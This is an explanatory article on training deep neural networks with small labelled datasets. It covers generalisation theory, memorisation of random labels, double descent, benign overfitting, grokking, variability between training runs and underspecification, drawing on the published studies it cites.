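# Learning from small datasets in deep learning, and how far the resulting models can be relied on

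## What is a small dataset, and what does it mean for a model to be reliable?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks to perform tasks from examples. These networks are programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Deep learning's best-known successes rest on enormous datasets. The image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in 2012 had 60 million adjustable numbers, according to *Breaking the data barrier* (Rather, Kumar and Gandomi, 2024), and its makers trained it on about 1.2 million photographs in a thousand categories. Many projects have only a few dozen to a few thousand examples, because a person has to supply the right answer for each one, and people who can do this are expensive or few.

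In medicine, *Impact of Dataset Size on 3D CNN Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Classification* describes networks trained on 20 to 50 cases of each type of haemorrhage to look for bleeding in brain scans. In ecology, Stiller, Dueñas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning image analysis for filamentous fungi taxonomic classification*, collected 606 images of soil fungi that they had grown in Petri dishes and identified by their DNA. They put the usual size of an ecological dataset at a hundred to a thousand items. Maithili has more than 13 million speakers, yet *SentiMaithili* (2025), a dataset of Maithili sentences labelled by the feeling they express, holds 3,221 sentences. Masakhane, a community effort in African-language computing, built a collection of news articles sorted by topic, and its Lingala part has 608 articles for training, according to Vangala, Peddi and colleagues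 (2026), in *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*. Some projects also have the people the data concerns help define and apply the categories (participatory annotation), as Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, did with journalists and activists who labelled news about the killing of women.

### How a network learns from labelled examples

A labelled example, or item, is one input, such as a scan or an article, together with the answer that a model should give for it. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds a number b called the bias, and passes the sum through a curved function φ to give the output φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The weights and biases of all the units are the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that together determine what it does.

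Training sets a network's parameters by trial and correction. Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues (2026), in *PRAISE*, give the steps in a guide for scientists who do not program. The parameters start at more or less random values. The network processes a small batch of examples, and a formula called the loss measures how far its answers are from the right ones. For sorting into categories, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct category. This loss is 0.11 if p was 0.9, and 2.3 if p was 0.1. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. The training program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss (new w = old w − η × gradient, where η sets the step size) and goes on to the next batch. It usually makes many passes through the whole set of examples.

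The starting weights and the order of the training examples are random, and the choice of which examples to train on is often random too. A single number, the random seed, fixes these choices, so anyone who records it can repeat the run.

A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a network with enough parameters can memorize them. Researchers therefore divide the data into three sets. They fit the parameters on the training set, choose between versions of the model using the validation set, and measure the chosen version on the test set. Achterweust and colleagues cite 64:16:20 as a conventional ratio, though there is no agreed best ratio. With 500 labelled examples, it gives 320 for training, 80 for validation and 100 for testing.

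The aim of training is generalisation, which means doing well on new cases from the same source as the training examples. A network overfits when it fits accidental features of the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. If the loss on the training set keeps falling while the loss on the validation set begins to rise, the network is overfitting, and a common remedy is to stop training at the point where the validation loss was lowest.

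A test set is needed as well because the validation score of a model chosen as the best of twenty versions tends to be too high, since the choice partly rewards luck. The test set avoids this problem only as long as nobody uses it to make choices. For this reason, Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues (2025) kept the test labels secret and limited the number of attempts in the contests they ran on learning from few images, described in *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors*. They still saw signs that some competitors had registered several accounts to get more attempts, but could not prove it.

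The words "from the same source" matter too. Vangala and colleagues found that 52% of the Amharic tweets in one training set were neutral in tone, while 67% of those in the matching test set were negative. A simple classifier trained with 100 labels scored 0.09 on that test set in macro-F1, an equally weighted average of performance over the categories that runs from 0 to 1. Much of what the classifier had learned was the training set's mix of labels, which differed from the test set's.

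### Why "small" has no fixed number

Hackenberg, Connor and colleagues note in *Small Data Explainer* that researchers have no agreed definition of small data, and their examples show why. Six patients are a small dataset, but six laboratory mice may not be, because people differ from one another far more than laboratory mice do. A few thousand documents are very little for training a specialised language model, while a few dozen patients may be enough for a simple statistical model of clinical data.

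The number of categories is the easiest factor to see. Bruintjes and colleagues gave their competitors 50,000 photographs, but these were spread over 1,000 categories, with 50 in each, and the organisers still counted the task as short of data. The 606 fungus images cover 190 species, or about three per species, and DNA could not settle the species for 319 of the images. The same images divide into only five phyla, the broadest groups, so the shortage of data is less severe for identifying phyla than for identifying species. Stiller and colleagues' classifiers did poorly overall, but the results suggested that colour, patchiness and speed of growth could help to recognise the broader groups.

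The variety of the cases matters as much as their number. Vangala and colleagues trained the same simple classifier, based on counts of short runs of characters, on growing numbers of labeled examples. In sorting news by topic, about 400 labels brought the median language to 90% of the score it reached with all its training data. In judging the tone of tweets, 400 labels brought the classifier to 78% on average, and in 11 of 12 languages the score was still rising when the labels ran out. From fitted curves, they estimated that reaching 95% of the full score would take a median of 575 labels for news and about 2,300 for tweets. Tweets are short and noisy and often mix languages, so a given word is a weaker clue. The exact numbers will not carry over to deep networks, which are much more complex, but the difference between the two tasks comes from the data.

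Wrong labels further reduce the effective size of a dataset. Suppose a yes-or-no label is wrong, at random, in a fraction ε of the items. Any link between an input feature and the label then looks weaker by the factor 1 − 2ε, while the chance fluctuations that can hide weak links stay about the same size. Those fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so, as a rough estimate, making up for the wrong labels takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many examples. That factor is about 1.6 when a tenth of the labels are wrong and 2.8 when a fifth are, so 500 labels with a fifth wrong are about as informative as 180 correct ones. Systematic errors are worse, because more data of the same kind repeats them.

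The largest factor is often what the network has learned before it is trained on the small dataset. In *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data*, Brigato and Iocchi (2020) trained networks from scratch on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, where random guessing scores 10%. With ten images per category, a hundred in all, their best network reached 32.5% accuracy. With 80 per category it reached 53%, and with 160 it reached 60%, so accuracy with 100 per category would fall between the two. All these results are slightly too high, because the researchers kept the highest test accuracy the network reached at any point in each run.

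Pretraining means training first on a large general dataset, and fine-tuning means continuing on the small one. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) tested a pretrained network on CIFAR-100, which has similar tiny photographs in a hundred categories. The network reached 82.6% with ten images per category, while Brigato and Iocchi got 32.5% with the same number per category on an easier task. Ten labels per category can be plenty for a network that has already seen a great many photographs, even though a hundred are few for one trained from scratch. However, the pretraining relied on labels that other people had given to other images.

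A hundred images per category are not always enough, even for a pretrained network. In *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification through a Benchmark Study* (2025), pretrained networks learned to classify images of skin disease, and their accuracy kept rising markedly as the number of images per category grew from 20 to 600.

### Four meanings of reliability

People who call a model reliable may mean any of four things, and a model can have some of them without the others.

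**Accuracy on new cases**, the most familiar measure of reliability, is the share of unseen cases from the same source that the model gets right. It can mislead when one category is rare. If 1% of the chemicals in a dataset are toxic, a model that labels every chemical non-toxic is right 99% of the time but misses every toxic one. Measures such as macro-F1 are designed to reveal this failure.

**Stability under retraining** means that a model would behave in much the same way if it were trained again with another random seed or on another sample of the same size. Equal accuracy does not guarantee stability. Two versions of a yes-or-no model that are each right in 80% of cases can disagree in up to 40% of them, if their errors fall on different cases. A patient's diagnosis could then depend on which version the hospital installed, even though both have the same average accuracy. The review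 *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Prediction of Sudden Cardiac Death* identifies this as a risk of small training samples, which can make a model unstable and its predictions for individual patients very uncertain.

**Calibration** is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to a set of predictions, about 80% of them are correct. A model that is right 90% of the time but always gives 99% confidence is more accurate than one that is right 70% of the time and always gives 70%, but it is less well calibrated. Calibration matters when staff use a model's confidence to decide which cases a person should check. The same review also links small training samples to poor calibration.

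Whether a performance figure can be trusted depends on how it was measured, not on the model. In the work on brain haemorrhage, networks sometimes earned deceptively high scores when there were few cases. For one type of bleeding, the score was fairly high with few scans of healthy patients, lower with more, and high again with many. Extra data seldom makes a network worse, so the early high score was more likely an accident of measurement than a real skill. One safeguard is to report the score with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of samples, usually 95%. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026), which sorts photographs of sea animals, reports an accuracy of 91.8% on the full training data, with an interval from 90.4% to 93.1%.

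The fungus classifiers show that a model can perform poorly even when there is good reason to believe its reported scores. Stiller and colleagues tested the classifiers on five different splits of the data, used a score that corrects for common categories, and published low results.

### Scarce training data and scarce test data

A shortage of labels affects both training and testing. In training, the network has less to learn from, which hurts its accuracy, stability and calibration. In testing, there are fewer cases on which to measure these properties, so the measurements are less certain. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test set has n independent examples, the measured accuracy typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true accuracy of 80% and 100 test examples, this is 4 percentage points, and about 95% of such test sets would give a measured accuracy between 72%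 and 88%.

The formula has no term for how the model was trained. Pretraining might raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 80%, but the typical error of the measurement would only fall from 4.9 points to 4.0. So pretraining, altered copies of the training images and simpler networks help with a shortage of training data, but not with a shortage of test data. For that, a project needs more labelled examples that it keeps out of training, or a better use of those it has, such as dividing the data many times, training a new model on each division and averaging the scores. In the simulations of *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), 20 such divisions were worth a test set 2.2 to 10.5 times as large as a single division provides. With only 5 to 10 labels, when a project most needs the gain, it was smallest, between 2.2 and 4.0 times.

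Scarce test data is arguably more dangerous than scarce training data. With a good test set, a team can see that its model is weak and decide not to use it, but a high score on 30 test cases could come from a good model or a bad one, and the team has no way to tell which.

In a real project, training and measurement also compete for the same labels. *BhashaSetu* (2026) had 502 sentences of Mizo, a language of north-east India, with the part of speech marked for every word. It used 100 for training, 100 for validation and 302 for testing, which gives up a good deal of learning for a firmer measurement. For Marathi and Bangla, where labels are easier to get, it simulated scarcity by training on 100 examples but kept 1,500 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Brigato and Iocchi likewise tested on the full set of 10,000 images even when they trained on 100. Such experiments are the right way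 to learn what a training method can do with few examples. They are a poor guide to what a team with 500 labels in total can achieve, since that team must also use those labels to choose its model and measure it.

*Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models* (2025) varied the sizes of the training and test sets independently for models that estimate depression risk from speech, drawing 25 random samples for each combination to measure the spread in results. It kept the validation set at 7,000 examples throughout so that model selection would not add noise, and it warns that studies with smaller validation sets should expect more spread than it found.

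Few medical studies plan for either need. Only 9 of the 20 studies in the review of heart recordings had more than 1,000 patients, and in most of them few patients later had the event that the model was meant to predict. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* finds that the datasets for training and testing such models are often too small and that researchers rarely justify their size. For models based on regression, an older statistical method, the program pmsampsize calculates the minimum number of patients needed to build a model, and pmvalsampsize calculates the minimum needed to check it. The required number is harder to determine for neural networks and other machine learning methods.

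## Why can a network fit its few examples perfectly and still fail on new ones?

Programs such as pmsampsize can give a minimum number of patients because a regression model has few parameters, which limits the patterns it can fit. A neural network usually has many more parameters than training examples. It can reach zero training error whether the labels are all right, some are wrong, or all are random. Some networks that fit every example classify new cases well, while others do little better than guessing.

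### What 500 examples can guarantee

Statistical learning theory relates a model's performance on a sample to its performance on new cases. Its simplest result applies to a single model fixed before anyone sees the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that the model's error rate on n independent examples differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 500 examples, the two rates therefore differ by at most about 0.06 with 95% probability.

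A trained model does not meet this condition, because the training program picks it from a large set H of possible models for doing well on these examples. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns that the fixed-model rule does not automatically provide a guarantee when a classifier is fitted and evaluated on the same sample.

The usual remedy is to demand that the limit hold for all the models in H at once. The chance that at least one of them breaks it is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is |H| × 2e^(−2nε²), where |H| is the number of models. Setting this sum equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves in the same way. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

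|true error − training error| ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

The margin depends on |H| only through its logarithm, so choosing among a few models widens it only a little. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats choosing a model on a validation set as this kind of learning, with a small H. With 80 validation examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.15 for one model fixed in advance and 0.20 for the best of 20. With 500 examples, a team could choose among about 550 models with a margin of 0.1.

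A neural network with a million parameters stored as 32-bit numbers takes up 32 million bits, so H has 2^32,000,000 members and ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With n = 500 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 149. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so this bound does not constrain the gap. Getting the bound below 1 would take about 11 million examples, and getting it below 0.1 would take 1.1 billion.

The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every model in H and every source of data. H can include settings of the parameters that are right on all 500 training examples and wrong nearly everywhere else, and for those settings the gap is close to 1. The formula has no term for how likely training is to end at one of them. It also counts every setting as a separate model, although many settings give identical answers.

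The VC dimension avoids the double counting. It is the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way, so it depends on what the models can do rather than how many there are, but it is still a worst-case measure. For networks built from simple on-off units, Zhao shows that it grows no faster than p log p, where p is the number of parameters, and that the resulting bound becomes useful only when there are roughly as many examples as parameters. The bound can be uninformative even for a small model. For a linear classifier with ten input features and 500 examples, the VC formula in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* gives a margin of 1.02, which rules nothing out because accuracy only ranges from 0 to 1.

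Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for another old approach, which gives each model h a weight P(h) before anyone sees the data. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/P(h)), so a model with a high weight gets a tight bound no matter how many other models the network could represent. If models with shorter descriptions get higher weights, this term is roughly the size of the compressed model. Wilson cites a guarantee that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability.

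That network was trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. With only 500 examples, Wilson's formula gives a margin of 0.5 only if the model compresses to about 340 bits, or 43 bytes. For a margin of 0.2, it would have to compress to about 42 bits. Anything fixed before training on the 500 examples does not count towards this total, so a pretrained network with only a small part adjusted has a better chance of meeting the limit. For a network trained from scratch on a few hundred labels, a separate test set gives a far tighter bound on the error on new examples.

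### Networks can memorise random labels

A network can fit its training images almost perfectly even when their labels are random. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this by replacing the labels of CIFAR-10's training images with random ones, which left no pattern to learn, while keeping the same networks and training settings. Training took only a modest constant factor longer, though the researchers had expected it to stall or slow down sharply. Theorists had hoped that real training on real images would keep networks away from the worst case without any help.

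| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing scores 10% on this task. None of the runs in the table used the usual measures against overfitting, such as penalties on large weights. Adding them to the Inception network with true labels raised its test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%, so they cannot account for most of its success on new images.

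The networks also fitted images of random noise, and did so faster than they fitted real images with random labels. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand categories, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without adjusting its settings. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, but their error on the test images rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels until they did no better than guessing.

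These results ruled out several standard explanations of why networks generalise. One was Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can match random labels. If the class can match them almost perfectly, the resulting bound is trivial. The VC dimension fails for a similar reason. Another explanation was uniform stability, a limit on how much the trained model's loss can change when one training example is swapped for another. It depends on the training procedure but not on the labels, so it is the same for a network that learned real categories as for one that memorised noise.

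A small network can memorise the labels of a small dataset. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples with d input numbers each. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input numbers, so about 4,100 parameters are enough to memorise the labels of 500 such images.

Wilson accepts the experiments but disputes the conclusion that generalisation needs rethinking. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, can also fit CIFAR-10 perfectly with some labels altered and still classify new images reasonably well. Similarly, a 150-term polynomial with larger penalties on its higher-order terms can fit pure noise, but produces a simple curve when fitted to simple data. Wilson argues that such models can represent almost anything but are biased towards simple solutions among those that fit. The weighted bound captures this, because a network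 that has learned real structure compresses better than one that has stored random labels.

This provides the formal sense in which large networks are simple that Zhang and colleagues asked for. It does not explain why training arrives at compressible solutions. Wilson writes that why larger networks are more strongly biased toward simplicity is an open question, with some partial explanations.

### How more data can make a model worse

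Linear regression is simple enough to show exactly how fitting noise harms a model. Nakkiran (2019) used it in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* to show that a model can get worse as its training set grows. As examples are added, the test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called sample-wise double descent.

In this setting each input x has d independent, normally distributed features with variance 1. The target is y = x·β + noise, where β is an unknown list of d weights and the noise has variance σ². Gradient descent starts from zero and finds an estimate β̂ of β. If the number of examples n is greater than d, β̂ is the ordinary least-squares solution. If n is smaller than d, infinitely many sets of weights fit all the examples exactly, and gradient descent finds the shortest such set, called the minimum-norm solution. The excess risk is the average squared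 error on new examples beyond the unavoidable σ². For these inputs it equals the average of ‖β̂ − β‖², the squared distance between the estimated and true weights.

Let X be the matrix with the n training inputs as its rows, and let e be the list of noise values. When n is smaller than d, the estimate is the sum of two parts:

β̂ = Pβ + X⁺e.

P keeps only the part of β that lies in the span of the training inputs. The pseudoinverse X⁺ converts the noise into the shortest weight vector that reproduces it. That vector lies in the span, and the part of β that P discards is perpendicular to the span, so their squared lengths add.

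A random n-dimensional space contains, on average, a fraction n/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. The discarded part therefore costs ‖β‖²(1 − n/d). The noise part costs σ² times the average sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, which for normally distributed inputs is n/(d − n − 1). When n is larger than d, the examples pin down every direction and only noise remains, with a similar cost. The excess risk is therefore

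‖β‖²(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n − 1) when n is below d − 1, and

σ²d/(n − d − 1) when n is above d + 1.

The table shows the results for d = 100, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.25.

| Training examples (n) | Cost of missing signal | Cost of fitted noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| 110 | 0 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

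Always predicting zero, which requires no data, gives an excess risk of 1. Training on 50 examples improves on that, but with 90 the model does far worse than predicting zero. It needs about 135 examples to match its performance with 50.

Each new example adds information about β, so the error from missing signal falls steadily. However, the model must also fit that example's noise exactly, and it has less room to do so as n approaches d. With 90 examples in 100 dimensions, only about 10% of a new input's squared length lies outside the span of the earlier inputs. To fit the new target while still fitting the earlier ones, the model can change its weights only along that small component. Fitting even a little noise therefore takes a large change in the weights, which distorts predictions for new cases. Once n exceeds d, the model can no longer fit every target, and the noise begins to average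 out.

The peak depends on fitting noise exactly. Without noise (σ² = 0), the excess risk falls steadily from 1 to 0, and with noisy data a well-chosen penalty on large weights removes the peak. In deep networks, the comparable point is the largest training set the network can fit. Nakkiran cites earlier experiments in which deep networks also got worse with more data, but Zhao notes that the shape of the curve depends on the noise, the signal, the features and the training method. A very large network trained on a few hundred examples usually has far fewer than it could fit, which corresponds to the top row of the table or further up, where missing signal is the main problem.

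### When memorising does no harm

Fitting noise is harmless when it barely affects predictions for new cases, and having many more dimensions than examples helps keep that effect small. In the linear model above, raising d from 100 to 10,000 while keeping 50 examples cuts the error from fitted noise from 0.26 to 0.001. But the error from missing signal rises from 0.50 to 0.995, so the model learns almost nothing. For the model to learn too, the signal must stand out from the many directions in which the noise is spread.

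*Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) proves that a linear classifier can meet both conditions. In the paper's model, each input is a signal plus random noise, and the signal points in opposite directions for the two categories. Some training labels are wrong. The classifier separates all the training examples, including the mislabelled ones, with the widest possible margin, which is the solution gradient descent tends towards on separable data.

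In the simplest version of the model, once the dimension is large enough relative to the sample and the signal is not too weak, the classifier's error on new cases approaches the lowest rate that the wrong labels allow. Theorists call this benign overfitting. It happens because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another, so the classifier can fit each wrong label along a direction that barely affects its predictions on new cases. The dimension may have to be very large, though. A lemma in the paper that allows inputs with extreme values requires, even in its most favourable case, a dimension above a constant multiple of n², where n is the number of examples. For 500 examples, that is a constant multiple of 250,000.

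The network also needs a strong enough signal, and the fewer the examples, the stronger the signal must be. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer transformer, a very small version of the networks behind language models. Each input has one part that carries the signal and one that is pure noise, and some labels are wrong. Let SNR be the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the noise, and N the number of training examples. If N × SNR² is above some constant, the network learns the signal, and its error on new cases approaches the share of wrong labels. If it is far enough below, the network learns the noise, and its loss on new cases ends above a fixed level even as its training loss goes to zero. The signal strength needed is therefore proportional to 1/√N, so it is ten times as high with 50 examples as with 5,000.

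Prior knowledge about the answer also changes how closely a model should follow its training data. In *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, Cheng and Barber (2026) studied linear models with at least as many weights as examples. They used a prior, a probability distribution expressing beliefs about the weights before seeing the data, and worked out the training error of the best possible predictor. A training error of zero means complete memorisation, and one equal to the noise variance σ² means the predictor fits none of the noise. The best predictor's training error lies between σ⁴/(V + σ²) and σ⁴/(1/J + σ²), where V is the variance of the signal under the prior and J, its Fisher information, measures how sharply peaked the prior is.

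When the prior makes the signal values independent and normally distributed with equal variance, V equals 1/J and the two limits are equal. With V = 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the best predictor's training error is 0.05, a fifth of the noise variance, so it follows the noisy targets closely. With a noise variance of 4, its training error is 3.2, four fifths of the noise variance, and following the targets closely would make its predictions worse.

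A more informative prior, such as one in which only a few weights matter, makes J large. Deviations from the simple pattern are then probably noise, which an accurate predictor ignores. Near-complete memorisation is then necessary only when there is almost no noise. Cheng and Barber found no simple rule for noise variances between 1/J and V.

Theories that predict when overfitting becomes harmful can be too pessimistic about real networks. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier analyses predicted a sharp switch to harmful overfitting that practitioners rarely see. They attribute this to the assumption that noise is distributed the same way in every category. When they let it differ by category in a two-layer convolutional network, memorising the peculiarities of unusual examples helped the network recognise other unusual examples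 of the same category.

In Xu and Chen's analysis, the upper limit on the error for unusual cases in one category rises as the other categories gain examples, which could be a drawback for unbalanced datasets. The actual error need not rise, but the result fits earlier observations that removing examples from the majority group can lower the error for a minority.

These models are all much simpler than real networks. They are linear or have two layers, and they assume a clean division between signal and noise. The theorem of Zhang, Wu and colleagues requires an input dimension of at least N⁴ for N training examples whenever the target training loss is 1 or less. For 500 examples, that is more than 62 billion, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 dimensions.

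Some of the best-understood mathematical limits describe very wide networks whose internal features barely change during training, as Huang and Deng note in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026). Real networks do learn features, and how networks of limited width behave with limited data remains a central open problem. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) places overfitting in most practical cases between harmful and benign, and much closer to benign, but says that nobody can yet tell in general which to expect, except in least squares.

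These theories are more reliable about the direction of the effects than about the thresholds. Wrong labels make memorising more harmful, a strong signal makes it less harmful, and the signal must be stronger when the dataset is smaller. A project cannot use the theories to calculate whether, say, 500 labels are enough.

### What happens on small image sets

In *Large Neural Networks Learning from Scratch with Very Few Data*, Linse and Martinetz (2022) trained three standard image networks, with 11, 43 and 140 million parameters, from random starting weights. They used no altered copies of the images and no penalties on large weights. Every network reached zero training error. The researchers averaged five runs for each setting, and the table gives the accuracy of the best of the three networks on each task.

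| Task | Categories | Training images per category | Best test accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes or motorbikes | 2 | 20 | about 95% | 50% |
| Aircraft models | 100 | 67 | 68.8% | 1% |
| Flowers | 102 | 20 | 54.9% | 1% |
| Bird species | 200 | 30 | 30.0% | 0.5% |
| Car models | 196 | about 42 | 24.3% | 0.5% |
| Car models | 196 | 20 | 6.8% | 0.5% |

Networks that fit their training images perfectly reached 95% accuracy on one task and 7% on another. Telling an aeroplane from a motorbike depends on large differences that show up in almost any 20 pictures. Car models differ in small details, which a network can easily confuse with the background, the colour or the camera angle. On the full set of car images, an older method with hand-designed features reached 69.5%, far above any of the networks. On birds, the networks did better than the older method, which reached 5%.

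Linse and Martinetz note that networks of this size have settings that fit every training image and get every test image wrong. Training never reached such settings, but the finite-class bound has to cover them because it applies to the worst case, not just the typical one. The results also do not support shrinking the network to match the data. The largest network was the best on aircraft at both training sizes, although it was the worst on cars.

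Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, reached a similar conclusion from a much wider set of experiments. They trained many types of network on subsets of four image collections, down to a few images per category. With about 2.3 ImageNet photographs per category, a network with sixteen times the standard number of parameters did no worse than the standard one. Instead of the peak in error that double descent predicts, they found at most a small bump, clearest in fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. Wilson, by contrast, shows a clear double descent in the test loss of a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 as its layers widen. The difference may be partly because Bornschein and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each setting and corrected the networks' confidence before computing the loss.

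Bornschein and colleagues also found that, among networks large enough for the full dataset, the type that did better on a small subset generally did better on a large one too. Linse and Martinetz saw the same pattern. If it holds more widely, a team with 500 labels could choose its type of network from results on a larger collection of the same kind of data. Bornschein and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and they measured every network on thousands of test images, which a small project does not have.

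A network can keep learning after it fits its training examples perfectly. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the equations in a table of division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. The network fitted its training equations within 1,000 steps but showed little sign of generalising until about step 100,000. It took nearly a million steps to approach perfect accuracy on the other equations.

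With less data, the network took much longer to generalise. On a related task, when the training set was about 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40–50%, so going from 30% to 25% would multiply it by roughly five to eight. For one of the rules, the network never generalised, even with 95% of the table. These equations follow exact rules without any noise, and few real datasets do, so training long after a perfect fit may not help in practice.

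Whether a network seems to be overfitting can also depend on the measure. Bornschein and colleagues found that the loss on held-out images often rose steeply late in training while the error rate stayed almost flat. The networks were becoming overconfident, and the loss depends on confidence as well as on the answer. It equals −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct category. If p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the network may get the image wrong both times, but the loss rises from 2.3 to 6.9.

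The researchers corrected this by dividing the network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, which they fitted on a tenth of the available data. The corrected loss then followed the error rate closely. The validation loss alone can therefore suggest serious overfitting when the network's decisions have hardly changed, which matters for teams that stop training when that loss is lowest. Stopping early can still help a little, because the researchers regularly saw a small drop in performance around the point where the training error levelled off.

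## Why do networks trained on the same few examples behave differently?

Training the same network twice on the same images gives two different models. They may score alike but disagree about particular cases, or one may work while the other does no better than guessing. Linse and Martinetz took the sensible precaution of averaging five runs for every setting in their image experiments.

### Where the differences come from

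Training depends on chance in the choice of examples, their order and the starting weights. Many training programs also use dropout, which switches off a randomly chosen share of the units at each step. In fine-tuning, only the small layer added on top of the pretrained network starts with random weights.

Hardware also adds a little variation between training runs. Computers round the result of every addition, and a graphics processor that adds thousands of numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. These tiny differences can grow over thousands of training steps. Reusing the same random seed therefore reproduces a run exactly only if the hardware and software also add the numbers in the same order.

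*A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) covers 415 papers that touch on such effects, mostly in work with text. Of these, 161 analyse the problem and 254 only acknowledge it, typically by reporting an average over several runs. Besides starting weights and the order of the data, researchers have studied the choice and order of the labelled examples in a language model's prompt. In some experiments, changing only the order of these examples took a model from leading results to random guessing.

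Nakkiran's linear model shows why a shortage of examples makes the starting weights matter. Each gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so training changes the weights only within the span of those inputs. Whatever part of the starting weights w₀ lies outside the span stays there. When there are fewer examples than features, a run that starts from w₀ instead of zero ends at

β̂ = Pβ + X⁺e + (I − P)w₀,

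where I is the identity matrix and (I − P)w₀ is the untouched part. Two runs from different starts then agree on every training example and disagree on nearly every new input. On average, a share 1 − n/d of the squared distance between the two starts survives training. With 100 features, 50 examples leave half of it, 90 leave a tenth, and 100 or more leave nothing. Deep networks are not linear, and they can have many separate solutions even when data is plentiful, but the principle carries over: the examples rule out some models, and chance picks among the rest.

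### Equal scores, different models

A test set of new cases from the same source may not distinguish between the remaining models either. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on such a test set. These models can behave very differently when people use them under other conditions.

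D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns: the rate b at which an infected person passes on the disease and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, cases grow at the rate b − 1/D, and case counts can be used to estimate only this rate, not b and D separately. Growth of 0.2 a day fits b = 1.2 with D = 1 and b = 0.25 with D = 20 equally well. About 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 48% at the peak of the second. When they fitted the model to early cases by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

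They found the same pattern in deep networks when they trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test set, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test set barely predicted its score on the altered images. Any two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of a harder collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

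Pretraining reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. Thirty fine-tuned copies of a much larger pretrained network disagreed on 6% of the ordinary photographs and 25% of the harder ones. In another test, 100 language models all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 at judging how similar two sentences are. But the correlation between their judgements and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some relied on gender stereotypes far more than others.

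The medical evidence is more limited. Ten copies of a network trained to detect eye disease differed more on photographs from a type of camera not represented in the training data than on the ordinary test set. D'Amour and colleagues compared the accuracy of ten copies of a skin-disease classifier across skin types, and for most types the variation was no larger than expected by chance.

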